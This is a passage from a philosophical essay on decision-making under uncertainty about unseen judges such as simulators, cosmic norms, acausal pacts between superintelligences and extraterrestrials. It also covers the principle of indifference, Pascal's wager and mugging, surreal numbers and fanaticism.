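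In many cases there is no finest division either. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, describes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. The chance that the next cube has a side of 1 cm or less is one half if all lengths are equally likely, but one eighth if all volumes are. The same problem could arise with a judge's criterion. Suppose a judge forbids civilisations to settle beyond some limit, and the agent knows only that it is between 0 and 20 light years. The chance that the judge would tolerate a colony 10 light years away is one half if all distances are equally likely for the limit, but seven eighths if all volumes of space inside it are.

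Restricting the agent to a finite list of criteria doesn't help. Norton arranges 13 squares in a diamond of five rows and five columns, and supposes that one square has been picked by an unknown method. If the rows are equally likely, the top and bottom squares each have a probability of 1/5, because each is alone in its row. Both are in the middle column, so that column has a probability of at least 2/5. But nothing in the diamond favors rows over columns, and if the columns are equally likely, the middle column has a probability of only 1/5.

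Philosophers have tried for more than a century to defend the principle against puzzles like this. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel examines the best-known one, in which three ways of drawing a random line across a circle give three different probabilities that the line exceeds a certain length. He concludes that there are only two strategies for resolving the paradox, that one fails and there is no reason to think the other will succeed, and that the paradox still refutes the general principle.

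Norton agrees with Keynes that an agent with no reason to prefer one possibility to another should treat them alike, but not that this means giving them equal probabilities. In his account of complete ignorance, every possibility that is neither certain nor impossible gets the same value, which he writes as I. "The judge rewards the gift" gets I, and so does "the judge rewards or ignores the gift", even though the second includes the first. Probabilities can't behave like this, because the probability that the judge rewards or ignores the gift must be the sum of the probabilities of those two outcomes. An agent that accepts Norton's account therefore has no probabilities to put into the expected-utility formula.

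### Reasoning from the purpose of a simulation

A simulator who went to the trouble of creating the agent's world presumably had a reason. In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) tries to work out how people should act given what that reason might be. By "should" he means whatever best satisfies ordinary human preferences, such as living longer, avoiding pain and being well thought of. He guesses at our descendants' reasons for running simulations by analogy with the simulations people make now. Some would be academic, made to learn what happened in the past or what might have happened instead, but perhaps the vast majority would be for stories and entertainment.

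His main example is a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, run for one night so that a person from the future can attend. If this guest wanders into the street, the computer may erase the party and simulate the street instead. A simulated partygoer who knew this and wanted to live would discourage people from leaving and make sure everyone had a good time. She would have less reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because she would never retire and her simulation contains no Ethiopia.

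Nobody knows anything so specific, but Hanson argues that this isn't necessary, because possible simulations affect a decision if, on average, they push it in the same direction. The table gives his main recommendations and reasons, and then what would follow if the simulation's purpose were research, or training and testing the people inside. Hanson mentions research but does not discuss training.

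| Hanson's advice | His reason | If the purpose is research | If the purpose is training or testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live for today | Many simulations end before history does | Holds if the study covers a short period | Reversed if the trainer wants patience |
| Care less about others | Distant people may be crude stand-ins | Weaker, since a study of society needs a society | Reversed if the trainer is testing how people treat others |
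| Be entertaining | Bored simulators may stop | No reason, and drama might spoil the results | No general reason |
| Take part in pivotal events | Simulators may prefer to simulate these | Partly holds, since historians also study turning points | No general reason |
| Keep famous people interested | Simulators may be playing them | No reason | No reason, unless the trainer takes part |
| Be praiseworthy | Some simulators may enjoy playing a moral God | No reason | Holds if the trainer's morality resembles ours |

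Some of this advice doesn't depend on a judge's wishes. Hanson advises living for today because the agent's world may end soon whatever the agent does. Only his advice to be praiseworthy involves a judge who rewards and punishes people for how they lived. For that case, he suggests looking for what the moralities of people willing to play God have in common. He jokes that it would be inconsistent of them to emphasize humility much, though he adds that morality is often inconsistent.

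If the simulation is run for research, following Hanson's advice could even be unwise. A historian who wants to know how people behaved in the year 2000 has no use for subjects who are performing for an audience, so the safest policy for a research subject is to behave as it would have anyway. Hanson himself notes that simulators may stop a simulation if too many people in it become confident that they are simulated, but that if many people in the original history also said they were probably simulated, it might be a problem if too few said so in the copy.

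The advice to care less about others assumes that many simulations contain only a few complete people. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, calculates that simulations of a single mind would have to be about 100 billion times as numerous as simulations of all human history before most simulated people were in them. By the same arithmetic, simulated parties of a hundred guests would have to be a billion times as numerous. But a small simulation might also need far less computing power. If the power needed depended only on the number of minds, devoting equal power to small simulations and to simulations of all human history would produce equal numbers of simulated people. However, the stand-ins for everyone else in a small simulation also need computing power, and Bostrom doubts that we know how much less they would need than complete people. He isn't sure that something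 could behave exactly like a person without being conscious.

Reasoning from purpose has one clear advantage over equal probabilities, which depend on how the agent wrote its list. It weights each purpose by how many people live in simulations run for that purpose, which is a fact about the world. Hanson's guess that entertainment predominates has some basis, since people today spend far more time on games than on historical modelling. But Bostrom gives reasons to doubt both of Hanson's purposes. Beings much more intelligent than we are might learn nothing from simulating us, and they might consider recreation an inefficient way to get pleasure when they could stimulate their brains directly.

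Even if the agent knew the purpose, it might not know which acts would serve it. Hanson advises making the world look likely to become rich, because the simulators' own history ended in riches. Bostrom points out that a technologically advanced civilisation might be too expensive to simulate, in which case the simulators would stop just as we were about to become one. In his 2024 manuscript on the cosmic host, Bostrom observes that a delay in building superintelligence may save the simulator money if the simulation runs until a fixed date, but may cost more if it runs until somebody builds superintelligence.

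### Norms that advanced civilisations might share

The agent would not need to know each judge's purpose if powerful beings tended to want the same things. Bostrom thinks they may. Clubs, countries and humanity as a whole have norms, and there could also be cosmic norms, which most of the cosmic host would support.

Bostrom suggests several ways in which advanced beings could end up with similar preferences. They might develop in similar ways. Some philosophers have thought that sufficiently enlightened people would agree about values, and societies with AI advisers and the technology to redesign themselves might drift towards the same arrangements. Bostrom doesn't consider our present disagreements strong evidence against this, since our technology is about to change greatly. Even AIs whose makers failed to give them the intended goals might, for all we know, mostly go wrong in the same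 direction.

Members of the host that started with different values could still coordinate by developing norms, as people do, or, if they never met, by modelling one another's choices and adjusting their own. Bostrom (2022), in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, adds that a civilisation might simply dislike disapproval. Other civilisations can disapprove of a type of act without knowing about every instance of it.

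Bostrom concedes that the host may be divided. He describes a spectrum from members working against one another, through members with unrelated aims, to a fully unified host. He thinks even enemies could share some norms, since two countries at war might both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop.

In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, Nick Bostrom guesses at what the norms would be. He thinks we should probably avoid harming things the host is likely to care about, and help others to cooperate for mutual benefit. We should also add to the resources under the control of cosmic norms, which might mean preventing human extinction and building AI. His guesses also include being modest, peace-loving, industrious and willing to learn. He suggests that everyone might be able to understand a short version, such as "Loving kindness". He says one good reason to save a bumble bee that has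 strayed into the house is to cooperate with "the great unknown".

The 2024 manuscript extends these guesses to superintelligence. Bostrom thinks the host may want us to build it, if it is cooperative, and may dislike delays that greatly increase the chance that we never build it. The host might also prefer an AI that is content with modest resources. People would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred, and an AI with the same preference would be easier to deal with. But if most members of the host were AIs that had all gone wrong in the same way, they might prefer ours to do the same.

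Bostrom believes we would have moral as well as prudential reasons to follow such norms. In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* he treats a community's morality as a slightly idealised version of what its members praise and blame. Communities can be part of larger ones, so the norms of the largest community might belong to a higher morality. On this view a powerful judge's wishes could help determine what is right, and the agent would have a reason to follow them besides fear of punishment. Bostrom acknowledges the worry that the strong would then decide what is owed to the weak. He replies that norms protecting the weak can arise, for example when one powerful faction needs the support of ordinary people against another.

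For cosmic norms to guide anyone, five things have to be true, each depending on the ones before it:

1. Advanced civilisations and AIs reason roughly as decision theory assumes.
2. At least some of them can coordinate over very large distances.
3. They have stable preferences about the universe at large.
4. Those preferences give us a moral or prudential reason to act.
5. Somebody on our side can find out what the preferences are.

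If an agent gives each of the five steps a credence of 0.8, assuming the earlier steps are true, its credence in all five is about 0.33. With a credence of 0.5 for each step, it is about 0.03.

Several of the steps are doubtful. Octopuses and dolphins do well without anything like our technology or institutions, so successful minds elsewhere may reason quite differently from us. Civilisations thousands of light years apart would wait thousands of years for each message, longer than almost any human institution has lasted, and could not easily check whether the others were keeping an agreement. They could avoid the delay by modelling one another, but this works best between minds that are already similar. Some civilisations might have no interest in what happens elsewhere, and others might hide. A self-interested agent can worry less about whether the host's rules count as norms, because a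 dominant civilisation could punish it for breaking a rule that nobody else accepted.

The last step is harder for an agent today than for the superintelligence Bostrom has in mind, which he expects to be much better than we are at discovering cosmic norms. He concedes that, without direct communication, we may have access to the host's moral opinions only through our own moral thinking. He recommends imagining how a neutral observer, or beings with a different evolutionary history, might see a question. This is a good exercise, but the agent is still relying on its own moral thinking, which probably helps explain why the suggested norms of modesty, industry and love of peace match what a human host would like in a guest.

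The norms also lose content as the host becomes more diverse, because a norm that suits every member has to leave out whatever any of them rejects. The guesses that remain can conflict. If people found microbes on Mars, the norm against harming things the host might care about would count against settling there, while the norm in favor of contributing resources would support it.

### Simulators who may themselves be simulated

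Bostrom's 2003 paper describes a motive that could influence simulators whatever their purpose. A simulated civilisation might become advanced enough to run its own simulations, just as one computer can imitate another that is imitating a third. IEET's *Why Running Simulations May Mean the End is Near* argues that the reasoning for thinking we are probably simulated also applies to our simulators, and to theirs, so there may be a very deep stack of them.

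Simulators have godlike power over the people in their simulations, but all except those at the bottom level of reality are also under someone else's power. Since none of them can be sure they are at the bottom, they all have to consider that their own simulators may reward or punish them, "based perhaps on moral criteria", and so have a reason to behave well. This includes the civilisation that really is at the bottom. Knowing that even this civilisation has a reason to behave well gives everyone else more reason to do so, in what Bostrom calls "a truly virtuous circle".

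The circle can start only if enough judges punish cruelty at the outset, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a simulator thinks it has a 0.2 chance of being simulated. It would lose 10 units by treating its own simulated people decently, and 1,000 units if a judge punished it for cruelty. If it thinks one judge in ten would do this, the expected punishment for cruelty is 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 20 units, so decency is the better choice. If simulators who reason this way also begin to punish cruelty in the levels they control, so that half of all judges do so, the expected punishment rises to 100. But if only one judge in 25 punishes cruelty at the outset, the expected punishment is 8, which is less than the 10 units lost by being decent, so the circle never starts.

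The circle would work equally well for other criteria. If simulators expected those above them to reward drama, they would have a reason to behave dramatically, and perhaps to demand drama from the people they simulate. The same calculation applies if "dullness" replaces "cruelty". Bostrom's argument explains how a moral criterion could spread and persist once enough simulators expected it, but his "perhaps" leaves open why they would expect it.

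Kindness has an advantage over drama because any simulator that might itself be simulated would rather live under a kind rule. That gives it a reason to hope for kind simulators, but it can expect them only if simulators tend to make the same choice. In that case, a civilisation that treated its simulated people well would have some evidence that its own simulators were treating it well.

The argument also has to account for plague and famine. If simulators above us follow a moral rule, it evidently allows a world like this one. Bostrom notes that advanced civilisations might prohibit simulations of their ancestors because of the suffering involved. If they did, there would be few such simulations and little reason to think we were in one, so the more confident an agent is that simulators are humane in this sense, the less confident it should be that it has a simulator. Bostrom replies that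 creating a human race isn't clearly wrong, since we tend to regard our existence as very valuable. In the 2024 manuscript he adds that a simulator could continue the lives of people who have died in the simulation.

A deep stack of simulations would also need a lot of computing power, because the computers at the bottom have to run everything above them. According to a summary on the website *The Simulation Argument*, *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* argues that we should not simulate our ancestors, because the extra load might get our own simulation shut down. A judge worried about that load might therefore punish us for simulating people at all, however well we treated them.

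### A common morality reached by bargaining

Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Hour I First Believed*, argues that superintelligences in different universes would arrive at morality by making deals. He published the essay on April Fools' Day and joked that an atheist who speculates about God on that date can claim to be kidding, but the argument is detailed enough to assess.

Alexander's argument begins with "acausal trade", an agreement between parties that never communicate. For example, two players in separate rooms must each choose to cooperate or defect, and each has a perfect simulation of the other. Each can use the simulation to find out what deal the other would accept and keep, so they can cooperate. Alexander thinks superintelligences in different universes could do this by calculating from first principles which other superintelligences exist. One that wants to protect conscious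 beings might turn an uninhabited star into paperclips. In exchange, one that wants paperclips would spare a young civilisation in its own universe.

Instead of making many such trades, the parties could merge their values. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips meets one that wants thumbtacks, and both know that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by rewriting themselves to want a 60–40 mixture of the two. Alexander expects all superintelligences to join such a pact, because each would satisfy its own values better inside it than outside.

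Under the pact so far, strong superintelligences would get more than weak ones. Alexander addresses this with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. God tosses a coin and asks you for $5 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, you would want to be someone who pays. Similarly, a strong superintelligence might give extra weight to weak ones, as insurance in case it had been weak itself. The pact would then maximise the total utility of everyone who joined, which is what utilitarians say morality requires. Its members might also reward mortals who lived by its rules, by simulating them and continuing their lives after death.

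For an agent trying to learn a judge's criterion, the argument is weakest where it moves from the members' utility to morality. An AI's "utility" here is whatever it wants, so a pact between paperclip and thumbtack makers would maximise paperclips and thumbtacks. If one superintelligence in a hundred cared about the welfare of conscious beings and all had equal weight, welfare would get one percent of the weight in the pact's criterion. That might still be a good deal for humanity, since a small share of a huge total could protect a planet, but the overall criterion would be very different from ordinary morality.

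Alexander gives three reasons why the pact's members would nevertheless care about mortals. Mortals with altruistic values would have created many of them. A future member might require the pact to have treated its creators well. And mortals who followed the members' wishes could have a kind of provisional membership. These are reasons to be kind to the members' creators, and they are weaker if most superintelligences do not share their creators' values. A superintelligence that cares only about its own universe has nothing to gain from deals with those in other universes, so Alexander is too quick to conclude that every sane one would join.

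### Extraterrestrials who might object to humanity

Judges that evolved elsewhere in our galaxy are a less exotic possibility than a pact between universes. In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) describe many ways contact could go, but they don't estimate the probabilities. They expect any extraterrestrials we meet to be more advanced than us, so the outcome would depend mainly on what the extraterrestrials wanted.

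They distinguish selfish civilisations, which intrinsically value only their own lives and interests, from universalist ones, which value the same things wherever they occur. A selfish civilisation might eat us, enslave us or remove us as a rival. Even a universalist one might want us gone if it decided that our resources could then support more life, or more of whatever else it valued.

Baum and colleagues also describe a universalist civilisation that values the survival of civilisations and would normally want ours to continue. But if it saw us damaging our own planet while expanding rapidly, it might conclude that we would one day destroy others. If it doubted that we could change, it might destroy us first, and it would have a reason to do so early, before we became harder to destroy. It could notice our expansion from a distance because greenhouse gases change the spectrum of light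 from the Earth. Baum and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the recent history of our atmosphere out of any message to extraterrestrials. They also advise against denying the damage, since the extraterrestrials may already know about it and catch us lying.

This strike would be more prevention than punishment, but it would still depend on our conduct. In another scenario from Baum and colleagues, extraterrestrials may be hiding to test whether we can create a sustainable society before we learn to travel between stars. They might then help or harm us depending on the result. The paper compares the scenario's implications for our behavior with those of living in a simulation.

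The argument for expecting cooperative extraterrestrials uses evidence that the other methods lack. We are likely to meet only civilisations that have lasted a long time. Aggressive civilisations may tend to destroy themselves, and those that grow exponentially may exhaust their resources and collapse, which could explain why none has filled the galaxy. The survivors would then mostly be sustainable and have less need to take what we have. On Earth, sustainable populations tend to protect their ecosystems.

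The agent can learn something from this filter about the judges that remain, but less than it might seem. A civilisation could be sustainable and still expand as fast as its resources allowed, taking the Earth's resources as it did so. One that protected its own ecosystem out of self-interest might not care about ours. The respect for ecosystems that would make some extraterrestrials good neighbours could also make them hostile to a species that destroys its own. A single civilisation may also contain factions that disagree, as humanity does.

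The scenarios also concern what humanity does together. One person's emissions are a tiny part of what an observer would see from another star, so even someone sure that a judge would punish humanity for ecological damage would hardly change the chance of a strike by eating less meat. Someone deciding what to include in a message to the stars would have more influence.

### Which methods give any information

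A method gives information about a judge's criterion if it changes the odds of reward against punishment for a reason connected to the judge. Assigning equal probabilities fails this test because the odds come from the agent's own list of possibilities. Arguments from hierarchy and bargaining can show how a moral criterion might spread or how several criteria might combine, but the result depends on what the judges wanted to begin with. Arguments from purpose and survival do better, because a simulator must have had some reason to build a simulation, and a civilisation that reaches us must have avoided destroying itself.

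Even with those two methods, we can learn little about how an unseen judge would view most acts. For instance, Hanson's simulators like a world that looks likely to become rich, and Bostrom's host may want resources and superintelligence, so both might favor human expansion. But simulators with limited computing power might stop us before we got that far, and Baum's universalists might see us as a threat. An agent that knows only this much has no good basis for saying whether expansion makes punishment more or less likely.

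An unseen judge may be slightly more likely to disapprove of gratuitous cruelty and destruction than to approve of them. Bostrom's cosmic norms, Alexander's pact and Baum's defenders of other civilisations all count against them, though Hanson's entertainers might enjoy some violence. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because these writers all start from human morality and could easily share the same mistake.

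Suppose the agent decides that a judge that cares about an act of cruelty is 55 per cent likely to punish it and 45 per cent likely to reward it, a difference of 10 percentage points. If there is also a one in a thousand chance that a judge exists, can reach the agent and cares about the act, the expected penalty for cruelty is one ten-thousandth of the full sanction. Such a judge would give the agent enough reason to refrain from something it wanted to do only if the sanction were more than 10,000 times what the agent would give up.

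## Handling infinite and astronomically large punishments

A large sanction multiplies whatever difference the judge's criterion makes between two acts. If the sanction is infinite, the agent's expected utility no longer depends on how likely the judge is to reward or punish an act, because half of infinity is still infinity. Finite sanctions avoid this problem, but a large enough one can outweigh everything else the agent cares about, however unlikely it is.

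### Tossing a coin over whether to comply

Pascal's argument works only if wagering for God is the one act with infinite expected utility. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, shows that it isn't, developing objections by Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.01 that a judge rewards compliance infinitely, and everything else at stake is finite. Complying is worth 0.01 × ∞ = ∞. Now suppose the agent adopts a mixed strategy, tossing a fair coin and complying only on heads. This is worth ½ × ∞ plus a finite amount, which is again ∞, so tossing the coin is as good as complying.

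The agent could also comply only if a die lands on six, or only if its lottery ticket wins. Hardly any act rules out complying later. Someone who ignores the wager and goes for a beer may still become religious one day, and so may a devil worshipper. If that chance is above zero, going for a beer and worshipping the devil also have infinite expected utility. Every act then ties for first place, so the agent gets no advice on what to do.

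If the judge inflicts an infinite punishment on those who refuse, then refusing, tossing the coin to decide whether to comply, and trying to comply all have an expected value of −∞. The coin may lead the agent to refuse, and an agent that tries to comply may fail, perhaps because it misunderstood the rule. If the agent thinks that both an infinite reward and an infinite punishment are possible, it has to add ∞ to −∞, and the sum is undefined.

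Doubting Pascal's premises does not prevent the tie, a problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "Pascal's Revenge". If an agent thinks there is only one chance in a trillion that the premises are all true, all of the agent's acts still tie, because a trillionth of infinity is infinity.

### Whether the agent must toss again

Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, replies that an agent that uses a die or a coin to decide whether to comply will end up complying anyway. Suppose it plans to comply only if it rolls a six, and it rolls another number. The expected utility of its plan is no longer infinite, just as a ticket with a 10 per cent chance of $500 is worth $50 before the draw and nothing after losing. The agent is back where it started, so if rolling was rational the first time, it is rational again, and with enough rolls a six is practically certain.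 Monton concludes that the agent may as well save time and comply now.

The Stanford entry describes Robertson's reply that the agent could use a bigger die each time. If it rolls a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided one, then a 16-sided one, and so on, and complies only when it rolls a 1, its chance of never complying is ¾ × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which approaches ½. Easwaran and Monton answered that an idealised agent could finish this infinite series in a moment and would then face the same choice again. They proved that if it rolls at uncountably many moments (more than there are whole numbers), with some chance of complying at each, it will comply with probability 1. They accept that nobody can physically do this, but think a real agent should do what the idealised one would end up doing.

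The weak point is Monton's claim that a failed roll leaves the agent with only finite prospects. Hájek had already denied this in a note, since an agent that might still come to comply in some other way keeps its infinite expectation. Monton concedes that he has no answer for people who might come to believe in God without trying, so his reply works only for an agent that can come to comply only by choosing to. Even that agent could decide to comply in 50 years. This plan has infinite expected utility as long as the agent has some chance of living that long, and no failed roll forces it to reconsider in the meantime.

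### Measuring outcomes against the best one

The usual justification for maximising expected utility starts from axioms about preferences. One of them, continuity, excludes infinite values. It requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If A is infinitely good, no such gamble exists, because any chance of A, however small, is better than B.

Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, gives up continuity, keeps the other axioms and works with ratios. He writes U(A, B; Z) for the utility of A relative to B, measured from a base-point Z that is no better than either. When all the utilities are finite, this is

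U(A, B; Z) = (u(A) − u(Z)) / (u(B) − u(Z))

With utilities of 30 for A, 10 for B and 0 for Z, the ratio is 3. The ratio is infinite if the agent would give up B for a gamble that gives any chance of A, however small, and Z otherwise. This definition uses only preferences between gambles, so it doesn't require infinite numbers.

The agent scores every outcome relative to the best one and chooses the act with the highest expected score. If a judge offers an infinite reward, that reward scores 1 and every other outcome scores 0. With a credence of 0.01 in the judge, complying scores 0.01, refusing scores 0, and tossing a coin to decide between them scores 0.005, so complying no longer ties with tossing the coin.

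For an infinite punishment, the punishment itself serves as the base-point. Bartha suggests treating all other outcomes as equal from there, since nobody would risk hell in order to improve on a life that was already tolerable. The punishment then scores 0 and everything else scores 1:

| Act | Chance of infinite punishment | Expected relative utility |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.005 | 0.995 |
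| Refuse | 0.01 | 0.99 |

If one attempt in ten to comply failed, complying would score 0.999 and would still be best.

George Schlesinger had already proposed that when several acts have infinite expected utility, the agent should pick the one most likely to win the prize. Bartha's ratios give a reason for this rule, so it is not just an arbitrary tie-breaker. But the ratios don't reflect differences in ordinary goods. A comfortable life and a wretched one both score 1, and the agent must compare them with each other separately to tell them apart.

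### Surreal numbers

In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) keep the ordinary formula but put surreal numbers into it. The mathematician John Conway devised this system, which contains all the real numbers along with infinite and infinitesimal ones. He builds each number by placing it between two sets of numbers he already has. For example, ω (omega) has 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on to its left and nothing to its right, so it is greater than every whole number. The usual rules of arithmetic apply to it, so ω/2 is smaller than ω, ω + 1 is larger, and ω − ω is 0.

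Chen and Rubio test the system on some simple gambles. Three coin tosses each pay an infinite amount on heads. On tails, the first pays nothing, the second pays 10,000 and the third costs 10,000. With the ordinary ∞, all three have the same expected utility, although it would be foolish to be indifferent between them. With ω, they are worth ω/2, ω/2 + 5,000 and ω/2 − 5,000. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of ω and a 10 per cent chance of −ω is worth 0.8ω, whereas its value was undefined with ∞.

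Now suppose that an agent has credence 0.01 in a judge who inflicts −ω on those who refuse, and that the agent loses 5 units by complying. Complying is worth −5, refusing is worth −0.01ω, and tossing a coin to decide is worth −0.005ω − 2.5. Complying is best, tossing a coin is second and refusing is worst. The finite loss from complying still counts, so the agent would choose the smaller loss between two equally safe ways to comply.

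Hájek considered a version of Pascal's wager that uses surreal numbers and found it untrue to Pascal, who regarded salvation as the best possible thing. If salvation is worth ω, then ω + 1 is better and ω² is infinitely better. This objection doesn't matter to someone who fears a judge, because a punishment needn't be the worst possible to be worth avoiding. But by the same arithmetic, a one-in-a-trillion chance of −ω² is infinitely worse than the certainty of −ω, so slight suspicions can dominate the decision even among infinite punishments.

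Both repairs produce recommendations again, but extreme ones. If one act has a 1 per cent chance of leading to an infinite punishment and another has a 1.0000000001 per cent chance, the agent must choose the first, however much it must give up in ordinary life. It can disregard a judge with an infinite sanction only if its credence in that judge is zero or infinitesimal. It also needs far more precise credences than our knowledge of what unseen judges want can support.

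### Infinitesimal probabilities

The number 1/ω is infinitesimal (above zero but below every positive real number), and multiplying it by ω gives 1. If an agent assigns a credence of 1/ω to the existence of a judge that inflicts −ω for refusing, its expected loss from refusing is therefore 1 unit. If it would lose 5 units by complying, it should refuse.

Chen and Rubio describe a person who might have an infinitesimal credence. Rene can enter a lottery with one ticket for every whole number, all equally likely to win $10. She would accept a ticket as a gift but wouldn't pay any sum for it, however small. Her credence in winning can't be zero, since she wants the ticket, and it can't be a positive real number, or she would pay something. Hájek mentions a similar argument that there are infinitely many incompatible hypotheses about which God one must wager for, and an agent with no reason to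 favor any of them might give each an infinitesimal credence. For example, for every whole number n, there could be a judge that punishes people who don't clap n times a day.

An infinitesimal credence doesn't always cancel an infinite sanction. If the sanction is ω and the credence is 1/√ω, which is infinitesimal, their product is √ω, which is still infinite. Hájek also describes a system in which each outcome has an earthly value and a heavenly value, and the agent compares the heavenly values first, so even an infinitesimal chance of salvation outweighs any earthly good. Bartha avoids the problem by assuming that there are no infinitesimal credences. In *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, Oppy (2018) argues that this assumption is unacceptable if infinitesimal credences are as respectable as infinite utilities. He is right that a theory needs a reason to admit one kind of number and exclude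 the other.

Infinitesimals are of little use to an agent worried about simulators. The simulation argument can support a credence such as 0.2, and ordinary evidence can't reduce that to an infinitesimal. If each new piece of evidence makes simulators ten times less likely, the credence after twenty pieces is very small but still a positive real number. To have an infinitesimal credence, the agent would need infinitely strong evidence or would have to start with one. Starting with one may be reasonable for the judge who counts claps, but it is hard to defend for a hypothesis supported by a serious argument.

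### Endless punishment with a finite amount of pain each day

Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, call the coin-toss problem "structural, but not substantive", because people can compare some infinite goods. An eternity of ecstasy is better than an eternity of moderate happiness. Anyone would also choose a 0.999999 chance of entering one heaven over a 0.000001 chance of entering another that is equally pleasant. A decision theory that can't rank these options correctly needs better mathematics, but the reason to care about an eternal reward remains.

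Their method assumes that a finite being can experience only a finite amount of pleasure or pain at any moment. For each option, the agent multiplies the daily amount by its credence that it will receive it, then adds up the results over longer and longer periods and compares the ratio of the totals. If moderate happiness is worth 1 unit a day and ecstasy is worth 100, the ratio is 1 to 100 however long the period is. A coin toss halves the chance of the reward and so halves its expected amount.

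Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.001 that a judge will punish refusal with 20 units of pain a day. Complying would cause 10 units a day for 100 years, or 365,000 units in total. The expected punishment is 0.02 units a day, which adds up to 73,000 units after 10,000 years and exceeds the pain of complying after 50,000 years. The agent can therefore reasonably ignore a punishment that lasts 10,000 years, but not an endless one.

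Jackson and Rogers apply the method to an imaginary man, Peter, who divides his credence among eight worldviews. He gives atheism a credence of 0.5, and it is the best choice over the first century, but in the long run only the worldviews with an infinite afterlife affect the ranking. Jackson and Rogers defend the view that possible infinite consequences deserve special attention, and don't claim that every wager leads to Christianity. Their argument for that view succeeds if the agent gives future days the same weight as present ones and the daily amounts settle into some pattern. A heaven whose pleasures varied without any pattern might have no ratio to calculate.

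Hájek notes that the total weight of an endless punishment depends on how much an agent cares about the future. If an agent cares 1 per cent less about each year than about the year before, an endless punishment of 1 unit a year adds up to 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100 units. Such an agent would therefore treat endless punishments as large but finite.

### Pascal's mugging

Finite punishments can still be large enough to cause trouble. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, imagined a stranger who says our world is a simulation and claims to have powers from outside it. The stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless he gets money. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* notes that this example involves no infinite utilities, so none of the repairs above applies.

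*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back more money the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him. When the mugger raises the offer to 20,000 livres, Pascal thinks he is even less likely to keep his promise, so the deal is still bad.

The mugger then claims to have magic powers that could give Pascal extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). He values the 10 livres at one happy day, which the mugger calls 1 Util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would have an expected value of 1 Util, which only matches the price. In Bostrom's telling, the mugger instead offers 1,000 quadrillion days. This raises the expected value to 100 Utils, for a profit of 99, and Pascal hands over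 the wallet.

Baumann (2009) objects that the mugger names the reward only after Pascal has committed himself to a probability, so the mugger can always choose a number large enough to win. This objection is fair against a mugger, but an agent that suspects an unseen judge receives no offer. It has to consider for itself how large a punishment might be, and it can always imagine a larger one.

Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. This seems wise, because someone who calculates a chance of one in 10 quadrillion is far more likely than that to have made an error, but the error could be in either direction. A one-in-a-million chance that Pascal's estimate was a thousand times too low hardly changes the expected value, but the same chance that it was a trillion times too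 low makes the offer far more attractive.

### Why every response has a cost

Most people think Pascal should keep his wallet. Giving it up would be fanaticism, which means letting a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweigh any near-certain modest one. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, 2024) shows that fanaticism is harder to avoid than it seems.

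Suppose a judge promises an agent ten more years of happy life for certain. It then offers to multiply the years by a thousand if the agent accepts a 99 per cent chance of getting them. That looks like an excellent trade. The judge then offers more trades, each multiplying the years by a thousand and the chance by 0.99. After 2,000 trades, the number of years is unimaginably large, but the chance of getting any of them is about one in 540 million.

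An agent that accepts every trade ends up giving up ten certain years for a gamble that almost certainly yields nothing. Beckstead and Thomas call this reckless. An agent that stops at some point is timid, because it rejects a thousandfold increase in the reward to avoid a slightly smaller chance of getting it. The remaining option is to consider each trade an improvement but the final gamble worse than the ten certain years. Then "better than" is no longer transitive, meaning that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

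Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues for the reckless option, at least where moral value is at stake. He doesn't deny that it seems absurd, but he argues that the alternatives are worse. People who reject fanaticism must decline trades like the ones above, or let their choices depend on tiny differences in probability or on distant events they can't affect. The argument is serious, but an agent that accepts it has no defence against the mugger. Three popular ways to reject fanaticism have different drawbacks.

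### Putting a limit on utility

The agent might think that no outcome can be worse than some fixed limit. If Pascal could never gain more than a million Utils, a chance of one in 10 quadrillion would be worth at most a ten-billionth of a Util to him, and he would keep his wallet whatever the mugger offered.

A limit is plausible for one person's pleasure or pain. Hájek considers the possibility that people have a saturation point, beyond which further rewards make no difference to them. A limit is less plausible for harm to others, because the millionth victim of a disaster suffers as much as the first.

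The limit also produces strange choices, which are examples of timidity applied to losses. Suppose the disutility of x days of punishment is 1,000,000 × x / (x + 1,000,000), which grows with x but never reaches a million. A punishment of 100 million days then has a disutility of about 990,099. A 99 per cent chance of a longer punishment has an expected disutility below 990,000, however long the punishment lasts. So this agent would accept a 99 per cent chance of being punished for trillions of years to avoid a certain punishment of 100 million days.

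Wilkinson's other objection applies if the limit covers the total value of everything that happens. The nearer that total is to the limit, the less an extra happy life adds. If ancient Egypt had more happy people than we thought, the total is nearer to the limit, so an agent might have to learn about ancient Egypt before deciding whether to gamble on saving lives today.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

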